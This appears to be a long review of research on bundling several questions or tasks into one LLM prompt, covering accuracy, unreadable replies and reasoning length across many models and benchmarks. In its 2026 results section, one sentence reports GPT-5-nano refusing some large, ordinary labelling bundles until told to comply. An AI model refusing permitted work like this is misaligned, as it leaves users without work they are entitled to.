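Writing the labels first almost completely closes the SelectAll gap for the two strongest models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B. The other five gain little or get worse. The researchers emphasise that the average rises by only one point and that lists still score below labels. But a lack of understanding does not easily explain the results for the two strongest models, which do equally well on the same texts once they can write the labels first. The weaker models may have had trouble with the longer procedure itself.

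SelectOne remains well below labelling even for GPT-4, and much of the gap probably comes from how it is scored. A review counts as correct only if the model lists it under the right class and under no other, so with two classes the model has to be right in two separate replies. If each reply were correct for 90% of the reviews, and the errors were independent, only 81% would count as correct. On the four benchmarks with two classes, GPT-4's labels were right 80% of the time on average. Squaring its accuracy on each benchmark and averaging the results predicts a SelectOne score of 66%, and the actual score was 69%. For Llama-3 70B, the prediction is 63% and the actual score 64%. Vicuna scored 28% against a prediction of 51%, so the double requirement explains only part of its failure. This check is rough, because errors in the two replies are unlikely to be fully independent, but it shows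 that a model could be as accurate in each reply as it is when labelling and still score some 15 points lower.

Two other results suggest that the format matters more than any fixed capacity. With two worked examples and five sentences per prompt, average accuracy on the grammar benchmark fell from 79.0% to 67.8% for bundled labelling and rose slightly, from 70.0% to 70.7%, for SelectAll, so the supposedly harder task became the easier one. GPT-3.5 scored 28.3% with an earlier wording of the SelectOne prompt and 41.4% with the final one, though the other models' scores changed little.

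On either reading, someone who wants to know which reviews are positive should ask the model for a numbered label for each review and use a program to pick out the numbers of the positive ones.

### Fifty questions about one conversation

In the experiments above, each question came with its own text, but companies often have many questions about one long text. Zhu, Zong and Rossouw (2025) studied this case at Dialpad, a call-centre software company, in *How Accurate Are LLMs at Multi-Question Answering on Conversational Transcripts?* A call-centre supervisor might want to know whether the agent gave a name, verified the account and offered further help. The model receives a transcript and up to 50 such yes/no questions. For each question, it returns an answer and the number of the utterance that best supports it.

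Human raters checked GPT-4o's replies for 50 calls:

| Questions per prompt | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes/no answers | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Correct supporting utterances | 90% | 91% | 86% | 85% | 81% | 75% |

Going from 5 questions to 50 raised the error rate on the yes/no answers from 4% to 16%. The prompt has to include the transcript either way, so the extra questions made it only moderately longer, and length alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The researchers did not test one question at a time, so the full effect of bundling could be larger or smaller than these 12 percentage points.

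Human rating was too slow for the larger experiments, so Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers to prompts of ten questions as the standard for every other condition. The human check suggests that about 5% of these answers are wrong. GPT-4o's answers matched this standard 90% of the time with 20 questions per prompt and 85% with 50. GPT-4o-mini scored 78% with ten questions and 79% with 50, and Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 76% to 79%, although the researchers describe a decline in all models.

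They also *fine-tuned* small open models, training them further on 2,000 transcripts with GPT-4o's answers. In a pilot, every training example had the same number of questions, and the models tended to return that many answers whatever the prompt contained, and to repeat themselves. The researchers fixed this by drawing the number at random, from 5 up to a maximum. With a maximum of 10, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 86% and 88% on bundles of 10 to 40 questions, though it had trained on at most 10 at a time, and 79% on bundles of 50. Without this fine-tuning, the same model scored 65% at 10 and 53% at 50. Fine-tuning also reduced unreadable replies from 49% to 12% at the largest bundle size.

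When trained on larger bundles, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both scored higher than GPT-4o on bundles of 30 or more questions. The claim that small models can "surpass GPT-4o" needs qualification, because they were trained on the answers GPT-4o gave to bundles of ten questions and then graded on how closely they reproduced those answers, including the mistakes. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to give, in one reply to fifty questions, nearly the same answers that GPT-4o gives in five replies to ten questions each. This is useful to a company that wants to save money, but only human ratings could show that the small models are more accurate.

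It is also unclear how unreadable replies were scored. The off-the-shelf Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on bundles of 50 even though 73% of its replies had formatting errors, so the answers in those replies can't all have been counted as wrong.

### Results from 2026

In the largest recent test, *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. Two human coders had already labelled each tweet for relevance, topic, stance on an American law about platforms, and whether it treated moderation as a problem or a solution. Each prompt asked for one of these four labels and included two worked examples per class.

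Six of the eight models lost less than 2 points on average between single tweets and bundles of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any size. The models from Google and Alibaba had lost 3 to 4 points by 1,000 tweets. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points from 250 tweets upwards and gave many unreadable replies, and GPT-5-nano was already declining at five tweets. Unlike the others, these two used some reasoning, which the researchers could not switch off, and more random sampling, which they could not reduce. GPT-5-nano also refused some large bundles until the researchers added an instruction to comply. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences, so it does not show that reasoning models in general are bad at large bundles.

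The averages hide changes in opposite directions. By 1,000 tweets per prompt, most models had lost 5 to 9 points on relevance, a simple yes/no label. On topic, which has six classes, several models became more accurate as bundles grew. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets show the model what the collection looks like and help it tell the topics apart. The earlier gains on SNLI, which has three classes, may have a similar cause. Both explanations are guesses for now. Only 611 tweets had a topic label, so each model gave just one or two replies at the largest bundle sizes, and the team used a single random order throughout.

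Other reports of gains are weaker evidence than they seem. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on social-science texts and found that one text per prompt was not the most accurate choice in more than half of its configurations. But it compared five bundle sizes, so single texts would come first only about a fifth of the time even if size made no difference. It did find a marked decline at 1,000 texts, especially with GPT-4o. In the survey experiments of *SCBO*, bundles beat single questions at every size tested, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's best results came at about 8 to 16 questions. Those bundles group questions by meaning, and one opinion helps to predict another, so the gain may not carry over to unrelated questions.

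For many current models, the greater risk is an unusable reply. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs for Political Science*, gave five open models ten items per prompt on 34 labelling tasks and measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against missed cases. With unusable answers counted as failures, bundling changed the average F1 by between −0.025 and +0.010, depending on the model. But an average over 34 tasks can obscure a severe failure on one of them. Gemma 4 26B gave unusable replies for 72% of the items on one task, and Qwen3 30B for 51% on another. With one item per prompt, the rate across all nine models in the study was 0.064%.

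Larger commercial models can also fail. In a separate check on ten tasks, gpt-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of the items on the task where Qwen3 30B had failed. In the main benchmark, Hilbig limited it to 2,000 output tokens per call, with reasoning at medium effort. If the same limit applied to ten items, the model may have run out of tokens, in which case a higher limit would help.

A score that leaves out failed items can hide such a problem entirely. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), F1 stays at 82% or 83% as bundles grow from 10 to 50 items, but the share of items without a prediction rises from 2.9% at 10 items to 8% at 40 and 41.5% at 50. The paper links the failures to the limits of the model's context window. The model may be an old one, since the paper compares its costs with those of GPT-3.5. Newer models have much longer windows, but abrupt failures like those in Hilbig's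 results are still possible. Hilbig recommends testing a bundle on 100 to 300 hand-labelled items before using it on a whole collection, and building in retries when the labelling instructions are long and have many classes.

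## Different kinds of task in one prompt

In a uniform bundle, one instruction covers every question. People who type a list of requests usually have a different instruction for each, such as translating a sentence, checking a sum and suggesting a title. A *mixed bundle* like this could be harder for a model, because it has to match each instruction with the right material, or easier, because the answers look less alike and are harder to confuse.

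There is little evidence on how combining different kinds of task in one prompt affects performance. A direct test would put unrelated tasks of different kinds in one prompt, score every answer, and compare the scores with those from separate prompts. Son and colleagues scored every answer, but the tasks in each of their prompts were related. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, added unrelated tasks but scored only one answer in each reply. Son and colleagues mostly found gains, while Gupta, Liu and Zou mostly found losses, which may be due to the difference in design.

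### MTI Bench

Son and colleagues built MTI Bench to study multi-task inference. It contains 25 combined tasks with 200 instances each, or 5,000 in all. Each combined task joins two or three sub-tasks from a set of 28 kinds, including classification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers drew the sub-tasks from existing datasets, assembled 32 combinations and discarded 7 as unsuitable. The texts are around 100 words long.

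Son and colleagues call the 13 tasks whose steps build on one another *Multi-Step* and the other 12 *Multi-Part*. In a Multi-Step task, the model might have to find the passage that answers a question and then answer the question. In a Multi-Part task, it might have to identify the tone of a passage and add up the amounts mentioned there.

The eleven models, all from 2023, are the June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and nine open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every prompt included one worked example with chain-of-thought, and the model had to put each answer inside a tag. The scores are joint accuracies, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

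| Joint accuracy (%) | Multi-Step, separate | Multi-Step, bundled | Multi-Part, separate | Multi-Part, bundled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.8 | 43.2 | 35.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.9 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.0 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.8 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.5 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
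| Tulu 65B | 1.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Tulu 30B | 8.2 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Tulu 13B | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Tulu 7B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 12.4 points for GPT-4 and 7.3 for Llama-2 70B, but it calculates them by subtracting the average separate score over both halves of the benchmark from the bundled score on the Multi-Step half alone (43.2 − 30.8 and 16.0 − 8.7). When both scores are averaged over the two halves, GPT-4 rose 12.1 points, from 30.8% to 42.9%, and Llama-2 70B rose 9.3 points, from 8.7% to 18.0%. The abstract therefore slightly overstates GPT-4's gain and understates Llama-2's. It also doesn't show how much the gain differed between the halves. GPT-4 gained 17.4 points on Multi-Step but only 6.8 on Multi-Part, which is closer to a list of separate requests.

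Even this smaller gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It is based on 2,400 instances, and if the two scores came from independent samples, the 95% interval would be 6.8 ± 2.8 points. But those instances come from only 12 combined tasks, and another 12 might give a different result.

Two of the smaller models did worse with bundles on average. Tulu 30B fell from 6.8% to 3.0%, and Vicuna 13B from 9.1% to 8.3%. The other small models gained, but they scored below 4% on separate prompts, where formatting may matter more than ability. Son and colleagues report that models often failed to produce the required format. If the separate-prompt scores mainly measured ability, one would also expect them to rise steadily with size, but Tulu 65B averaged 3.0%, less than half of Tulu 30B's 6.8%.

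The baseline is not quite separate prompting either, because the prompt for the second sub-task included the model's own answer to the first, as in a conversation. The second answer could therefore draw on the first in both conditions. Only the bundle let the model see the second sub-task before answering the first, and an ablation by the same team suggests that this often helps.

The researchers also looked at 107 cases that GPT-4 got right only in the bundle. These can be only a fraction of such cases, since a gain of 12 points over 5,000 instances is about 600. In 25% of the 107, GPT-4 had given no answer in the separate condition, apparently because it rated none acceptable, and in 8% it had given several, whereas in the bundle it gave exactly one. It used information from the later task in 6% and planned its solution first in 3%, while the remaining 58% showed no pattern. A third of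 these improvements thus came from giving exactly one answer, which an explicit instruction might also have achieved with separate prompts.

Son and colleagues also tested uniform bundles, which put the same sub-task from several instances in one prompt. GPT-4's joint accuracy was 32.2% with uniform bundles and 42.9% with mixed ones. For GPT-3.5 the scores were 18.6% and 23.9%, and for Llama-2 70B 7.9% and 18.0%. These differences don't necessarily show that variety helps, because each mixed bundle dealt with a single instance, whereas the uniform bundles combined material from unrelated instances. The researchers suspect that the unrelated material confused the models. If so, a list of unrelated requests could confuse them in the same way.

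The researchers' test of independence showed that even the Multi-Part sub-tasks are related. Relatedness could explain why GPT-4 gained more on Multi-Step, where the sub-tasks are more closely connected. But GPT-3.5 gained about 2.5 points on both halves of the benchmark, and Llama-2 70B gained more on Multi-Part. The benchmark therefore can't be used to reliably estimate the effect of bundling unrelated tasks.

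### Translations, summaries and conversations

Exact matching does not suit tasks with many acceptable answers, so Son and colleagues built another set of 11 combined tasks, mainly from translation and summarisation. They scored the replies with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording a reply shares with a reference text in the same order.

Here bundling lowered the score on the first sub-task for ten of the eleven models. GPT-4 fell from 0.47 to 0.39, GPT-3.5 from 0.48 to 0.38, and Llama-2 70B from 0.35 to 0.27. The final scores, listed separately, fell for nine models, though GPT-4's only went from 0.39 to 0.38. The researchers cite this 0.01 difference as evidence that the two methods work equally well for GPT-4, but they overlook its 0.08 drop on the first sub-task.

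Son and colleagues suggest that bundling brings less benefit here because the tasks are less connected. An instruction to summarise a text gives a model little help in translating one. This fits the idea that relatedness caused the gains on the main benchmark, but answer length and the scoring method also changed. ROUGE-L is also a crude measure, because a good translation loses points for using synonyms and a summary may lose points for being short. If a model writes more briefly when it has two texts to produce, its score can fall even without mistakes.

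A third test used MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. GPT-4 compared each model's bundled and separate replies and chose the better one. It preferred the bundled replies 58% of the time on average across the models, 65.2% of the time for Llama-2 70B, and 71.9% of the time for its own replies. Later turns in a conversation often follow up on earlier ones, so these requests were probably related too. GPT-4's preference for a reply doesn't show that its answers are more accurate.

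### Several tasks about one film review

Gozzi and Di Maio (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Prompt Strategies for LLMs*, tested the kind of task combination that businesses use to process text. For each of 1,000 film reviews, five small open models had to identify the sentiment, list the people, places and organisations mentioned, and return both results with a copy of the review in JSON. One condition put all of this in a single prompt. The other used three prompts, one for the sentiment, one for the names and one for assembling the results.

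| Separate → combined (%) | Correct sentiment | Share of names found | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.5 → 90.0 | 56.9 → 54.1 | 0.8 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 82.7 → 80.8 | 30.8 → 24.3 | 8.8 → 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0 → 83.7 | 46.0 → 42.1 | 9.4 → 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.8 → 87.2 | 33.5 → 28.0 | 15.5 → 2.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 50.8 → 48.3 | 23.8 → 11.1 | 30.7 → 25.3 |

Gozzi and Di Maio conclude that neither separate prompts nor a combined prompt is better for every model. But much of the variation in the sentiment scores comes from unreadable replies, which counted as zero. With the combined prompt, Mistral gained 15.4 points on sentiment, while its share of unreadable replies fell by 12.6 points. Counting only readable replies, its accuracy was about 85% with separate prompts and 90% with the combined one. The same calculation reduces Llama's gain from 2.7 points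 to about half a point and increases Qwen2's loss from 2 points to 7. The separate condition also included an extra step, assembling the results, where a reply could go wrong, so the comparison measures more than the effect of bundling.

The results for names are more consistent. All five models found fewer of the names with the combined prompt, even though most of them gave fewer unreadable replies. For four of the five, a larger share of the names they listed was correct. These models apparently wrote shorter, more cautious lists when the prompt included other tasks. Users could easily miss this, because a short list can look complete.

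The same two researchers, Di Maio and Gozzi (2025), then added tasks to a prompt one at a time in *Degradation of Multi-Task Prompting Across Six NLP Tasks and LLM Families*. They had six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters process 500 film reviews. The first prompt asked only for a copy of the review in JSON. Later prompts added a translation into Italian, then the sentiment, the emotion, the genre, and finally the names.

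Sentiment accuracy hardly changed. As the prompt grew from three tasks to six, it stayed within a range of 2.5 points for every model. The emotion and genre labels suffered much more in some models:

| Accuracy (%) | Emotion, 4 tasks | Emotion, 6 tasks | Genre, 5 tasks | Genre, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 33.8 | 57.8 | 30.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 8.6 | 63.6 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 41.1 | 29.2 | 52.6 | 44.2 |
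| Gemma 3 4B | 31.1 | 1.5 | 38.4 | 3.2 |

Qwen3 4B, by contrast, scored between 42.5% and 45.9% on emotion throughout and lost only 3.7 points on genre. The sixth model, Granite 3.1 3B, did badly on both labels at every stage.

Di Maio and Gozzi attribute the losses to competition for resources inside the models, but Gemma's scores suggest a different problem. With five emotions and ten genres to choose from, random guesses would have been right 20% and 10% of the time. Gemma scored 1.5% and 3.2%, so it probably left the fields empty, used labels not on the list, or repeated one rare label. Counting the missing and invalid labels would show whether Gemma had stopped answering these questions properly or had become worse at judging reviews.

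Some gains are equally hard to interpret. When the prompt also asked for the sentiment, Llama's translation score rose from 12.2 to 31.6 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. The researchers suggest that thinking about sentiment helps with translation, but such a large jump may instead mean that the model mishandled the shorter prompt, for instance by leaving some reviews untranslated.

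The researchers also tested only one of the six tasks, copying, on its own. Five models copied slightly less accurately with six tasks than with one, while DeepSeek R1 7B's accuracy rose from 32.0% to 70.6%. For the other five tasks, the study shows how performance changes as the bundle grows, but not how it compares with doing each task separately. All six tasks concern the same review, so neither study shows how models handle unrelated requests.

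### Adding an unrelated task

Gupta and colleagues took their approach from research on human learning, which distinguishes the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty caused by its presentation. They kept a target problem the same and changed what surrounded it. They used three types of problem: solving an arithmetic word problem, tracing a chain of five steps back to its start, and working out a hidden rule (such as putting an exclamation mark before a code) from examples and applying it to a new case.

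Each prompt contained ten problems, or five for the hidden rules, and an instruction to answer only the one repeated at the end. The researchers then added one of three extra tasks: remembering the words TIGER, RED and JULY, counting how often "the" appears in the text, or multiplying 34 by 26 without showing working. The model had to report the result in an extra field of its reply. The table shows the average accuracy of five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 problems of each type.

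| Accuracy on the target problem (%) | No extra task | Memory | Counting | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Chains of steps | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Hidden rules | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

The average loss over the nine comparisons is 3.6 points. The small gain on word problems with the memory task comes entirely from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 73.0% with that task and to 70.0% with multiplication, for unclear reasons. The other four models did worse on word problems with every extra task, losing an average of 3.4 points with memory, 6.8 with counting and 6.9 with multiplication. Over all 45 combinations of model, problem type and extra task, accuracy fell in 36, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 3. Noise could explain many of the individual differences, but probably not such a lopsided split.

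Remembering three words or multiplying two numbers has no bearing on the target problem, so these results are better evidence about unrelated tasks than those from MTI Bench. But the set-up is harsher than an ordinary list of requests. The prompt tells the model to answer only the repeated question, then requires a second result, and this contradiction may cause errors. It also forbids showing any working, which makes the multiplication unusually awkward. The three words and the two numbers were the same in every prompt, so a different memory or arithmetic task might have had a different effect. And since the researchers scored only the target answer, we don't know how often the models got both tasks right.

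Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell harder presentations of a problem from easier ones, using the model's internal activations as it read the prompt. After training on other changes, such as added text and shuffled sentences, the classifier could not recognise prompts with an extra task. It scored 0.458, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four pairs of examples, its score rose to 0.971. An extra task therefore seems to affect the model differently from extra text. But the classifier may have learned only to detect an added instruction, which may not be what causes the errors.

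### Questions about other documents

The same study includes a more realistic test with two leading models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two open models. On CUAD, a set of commercial contracts, the models had to extract the words that answer a legal question. On QASPER, they answered questions about research papers. The researchers first gave each model only the relevant text, then added four other texts for it to ignore, and then asked questions about those texts too. They scored the target answer with F1, which here measures how closely its words match the reference answer.

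| F1 on the target question (%) | Contracts: own text only | Contracts: four more texts | Contracts: also questions on them | Papers: own text only | Papers: four more texts | Papers: also questions on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 42.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 42.3 | 29.9 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.8 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 44.6 | 29.9 | 24.5 |
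| Qwen3 32B | 76.1 | 71.6 | 54.2 | 45.1 | 31.1 | 24.8 |

Comparing the first and last columns for each dataset approximates the choice between a separate prompt and a bundle. Bundling loses 14 to 22 points on contracts and 20 to 22 on papers, far more than most current models lose on short labelling questions. The middle columns help separate the effect of the extra texts from that of the extra questions. On contracts, the extra texts account for most of GPT-5's loss, while the two Qwen models lose most when they have to answer the extra questions as well, with the texts already in the prompt.

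This loss may not consist entirely of wrong answers. With the extra questions, the standard error of Qwen3 14B's contract scores fell from 2.4 points to 2.1. If the questions had turned a random quarter of its answers into complete misses and left the rest unchanged, the average would have fallen by about as much as it did, but the scores would have become more spread out and the standard error would have risen to about 3. Many answers therefore probably matched the reference in part, perhaps because the model copied too much or too little of the contract. A lawyer might still find some of these answers usable.

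In another condition, the model had to summarise the four other texts instead of answering questions about them. This lowered F1 on the target question by 1.2 to 6.5 points, compared with 5.1 to 17.8 for the extra questions, and the drop was smaller for all four models on both datasets. Differences of a point or two mean little here, since two sets of scores for five texts with no extra task differ by up to 2.2 points. Still, this is some evidence that adding a different kind of task interferes less than adding more of the same kind.

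The team's experiments with extra problems that the model only had to ignore partly support this. When the extra problems came from the same subject area as the target but required different reasoning, accuracy was 8.1 points lower on word problems and 31.3 points lower on hidden rules than when they came from a different area. On chains of steps, it was 4.0 points higher. Gupta and colleagues explain that the model can pick up the wrong operation or rule from the extra problems, whereas the names in a question about a chain identify the right chain. A mixed list may therefore be safer than a uniform one when similar questions are easy to confuse, but the models in this test did not have to answer the extra problems.

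## Hard problems and reasoning models

Most of the bundled questions discussed so far need only a word, a number or a short phrase as an answer. A hard mathematics problem can take a reasoning model more than 10,000 tokens of working, and in a bundle the working for every problem goes into one reply. Two studies from 2025 measured how bundling hard problems affects accuracy and reached opposite conclusions. Pan and colleagues found that models lose a large part of their accuracy when they get several competition problems at once. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, found that bundling cuts the amount of reasoning by three quarters and slightly raises accuracy. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

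### Losses on competition problems

Pan and colleagues tested 34 models, most of them reasoning models, on seven benchmarks. GSM8K contains school math problems, MATH500 and AMC23 contain competition problems of medium difficulty, and AIME24 and AIME25 contain much harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of an American competition. The other two are LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond. They used larger bundles for the easier benchmarks.

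| Accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 (%), with the four bundle sizes | Separate | Smallest bundle | Next | Next | Largest bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (3, 6, 9, 12) | 96.2 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| MATH500 (3, 5, 7, 9) | 97.0 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 88.8 |
| AMC23 (3, 5, 7, 9) | 93.8 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 69.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (2, 3, 4, 5) | 70.2 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 60.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (2, 3, 4, 5) | 63.4 | 50.5 | 44.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
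| AIME24 (2, 3, 4, 5) | 81.7 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 31.3 |
| AIME25 (2, 3, 4, 5) | 68.8 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 31.7 | 22.0 |

The main results average the four bundle sizes. On average, bundling lowered R1's accuracy from 96.20% to 96.16% on GSM8K, but from 81.66% to 52.49% on AIME24. Its accuracy fell by about 15 points with just two AIME problems in a prompt, but by less than half a point with twelve GSM8K problems. The size of the AIME loss is uncertain because each AIME set has only 30 problems, but all 34 models lost accuracy on both sets, so the direction is clear.

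The averages in the main results are too low for three commercial models, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their AIME24 averages match the detailed results only without the bundles of two, and their AIME25 averages only without the bundles of two and three. Gemini's AIME24 average is 26.6% in the main results but 36.4% over all four bundle sizes. The losses are still large after this correction. On AIME24, Gemini falls from 76.7% to 36.4%, o3-mini from 79.2% to 37.8%, and o4-mini from 73.3% to 52.9%.

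Difficulty explains much of the pattern but not all of it. Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small model from Nvidia, solved 91.4% of the GSM8K problems when it got them separately, 34.9% in bundles of nine and 18.7% in bundles of twelve. It still solved 82.2% of the problems in bundles of nine from MATH500, which is harder. It may have skipped GSM8K problems or written its answers in a form that the parser missed, since it could clearly still do school arithmetic. The subject also matters. With separate prompts, R1-32B, the smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, scored higher on precalculus (98.2%) than on pre-algebra (94.3%), but in bundles of nine it scored lower on precalculus (90.7%) than on pre-algebra (92.5%).

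Pan and colleagues wanted to make old benchmarks difficult again, and bundling does separate models that score similarly on single problems. R1-32B and the 7-billion-parameter R1-7B scored 94.60% and 93.00% on MATH500 when each problem had its own prompt, but averaged 88.97% and 66.75% when problems were bundled. Using a second model to extract the answers narrows the 22.2-point gap only to 21.6 points, so the parser accounts for little of it.

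It is less clear what the bundled score measures. R1-7B can solve 93% of these problems separately, so its bundled score of 66.75% reflects trouble with replies that must cover many problems, rather than weaker mathematics. This trouble can reverse a ranking. On separate MATH500 problems, the smallest R1 sibling, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.4%, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't write a long chain of reasoning, scored 73.0%. In bundles, the R1 model averaged 42.5% and the Qwen model 53.9%. Anyone choosing between the two should compare their scores for the way they plan to use the model.

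### What goes wrong in the replies

Pan and colleagues sorted four models' failures on AIME24 by type. For R1, skipped questions and reasoning errors together make up 42.00%, while truncated output, endless repetition and errors in the final summary are rare. For Light-R1-7B, a further-trained version of R1-7B, repetition and truncation make up 48.90%.

The researchers describe these percentages as shares of the loss in performance. That seems unlikely, since 58% of R1's loss would then come from error types that they call rare. The 42% figure fits better as a share of all answers. R1 got 47.5% of its bundled AIME24 answers wrong on average, so the other error types would account for about 5% of answers.

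Some wrong answers came from the model switching to a problem that wasn't in the prompt, rather than from a miscalculation. In one reply, R1-7B worked out that a grid has 294 paths of a certain kind, but its final summary discussed arranging the letters of the word ROOT, which appeared in neither question, and gave the answer 12. In another, the model finished a geometry problem and moved on to one about complex numbers, but replaced the expression in the question with a function it had made up. A grader would mark both answers wrong, although the model failed to solve the problem only in the second case.

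The output limit explains little of this, at least for R1-7B and R1-32B, whose scores hardly changed when Pan and colleagues raised it. A model that keeps repeating the same sentence will fill any extra space, and more space doesn't help a model that has skipped a question or settled on a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues did not repeat the check on R1 itself, but its replies rarely hit the limit.

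### Shorter reasoning and higher scores

Srivastava and colleagues started from a different problem. Reasoning models often *overthink*, or keep reasoning long after they can answer. When asked whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, R1 gave the right answer at once, then kept reasoning about whether the question was a trick. The researchers suspected that putting several questions in one prompt would reduce overthinking.

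They tested R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 100 questions from each of 13 benchmarks, using bundles of 5, 10 and 15 questions. Every bundle came from a single benchmark. Averaged over both models, reasoning fell from 2,950 tokens per question with separate prompts to 710 in bundles of 15, and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. The table shows some of the results.

| Accuracy (%) | o1, separate | o1, bundles of 15 | R1, separate | R1, bundles of 15 |
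|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 97 | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| Last letters (joining the last letters of several names) | 95 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| IIT-JEE (Indian engineering entrance exam) | 87 | 91 | 88 | 91 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 79 | 82 | 80 | 91 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 88 | 91 | 42 | 44 |
| BBEH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 42 | 43 | 80 | 83 |
| SciTab (checking claims against scientific tables) | 70 | 71 | 71 | 97 |
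| Average of all scores | 75.0 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 79.4 |

The average counts 16 scores, because one of the 13 benchmarks, on extracting events from text, contributes four.

The researchers say accuracy rises because bundling reduces overthinking, which can prevent a model from answering at all. In their main example, R1 had to join the last letters of "Oswaldo José Luis Sheldon Tara". It found the correct answer, "oésna", within a few hundred tokens, but kept reasoning about upper and lower case, whether é counts as a plain e, and how a programming language would store the letter. After more than 5,000 tokens the connection timed out, and the question counted as wrong. When the same question shared a prompt with others like it, R1 answered them all briefly and correctly.

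They also had people mark signs of overthinking in 500 chains of reasoning. After adjusting for length, R1 showed about 59% fewer signs in bundles of five than with separate prompts. On five arithmetic puzzles, it wrote "wait" 21 times when given them separately and once when given them together. The researchers report that the models picked up patterns from similar questions in the same bundle, which may have helped on tasks with an unusual answer format.

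Srivastava and colleagues tested a simpler remedy for overthinking by adding "Use no more than 100 tokens in thinking" to separate prompts for two of the tasks. On Game of 24, where the model has to make 24 out of four numbers, this reduced reasoning less than bundling did and lowered accuracy more. R1's reasoning fell from 2,301 tokens to 1,256, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. For o1, reasoning fell from 2,361 tokens to 1,952, and accuracy fell from 96% to 45%. In bundles of 15, R1 used 171 tokens per puzzle and solved 95%, while o1 used 246 and solved 96%.

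This shows that a strict numerical limit works badly, but perhaps not that instructions in general do. A hundred tokens is very little for such a puzzle. When told "Think for only 10 seconds" instead, R1 used 38% fewer tokens on Game of 24 with a loss of one point, and 45% fewer on the last-letter task with a loss of two. A request to be brief without a number might have done better still, but the researchers didn't report testing one. *Plan and Budget*, a paper on dividing up reasoning effort, warns that fixed limits can also leave too little reasoning for the harder problems.

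Srivastava and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why bundling shortens the reasoning, and they make clear that they have tested none of them:

- Models may be inclined to keep a whole reply within a certain length, which leaves less room for each question.
- A brief answer to one question may lead a model to answer the following ones in the same style.
- The presence of many questions may signal that no single one needs exhaustive treatment.

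The second hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, since Pan and colleagues found that R1 is already briefer on the first question of a bundle. Another possible cause is the prompt, which gives the number of questions and includes an instruction to "plan in advance to answer cheaply and efficiently". Separate prompts use the same template, but there is more to plan when there are 15 questions. Testing the same bundles without that instruction would show how much it contributes.

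### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' averages differ partly because the studies cover different problems. Srivastava and colleagues included no AIME problems, and several of their tasks, such as counting objects or joining letters, are easy for a reasoning model. On GSM8K, which is easy for R1, both studies found that R1 lost at most two points. A model may need thousands of extra tokens to solve an AIME problem, but on an easy problem they help little and can hurt if the model abandons a correct answer or times out.

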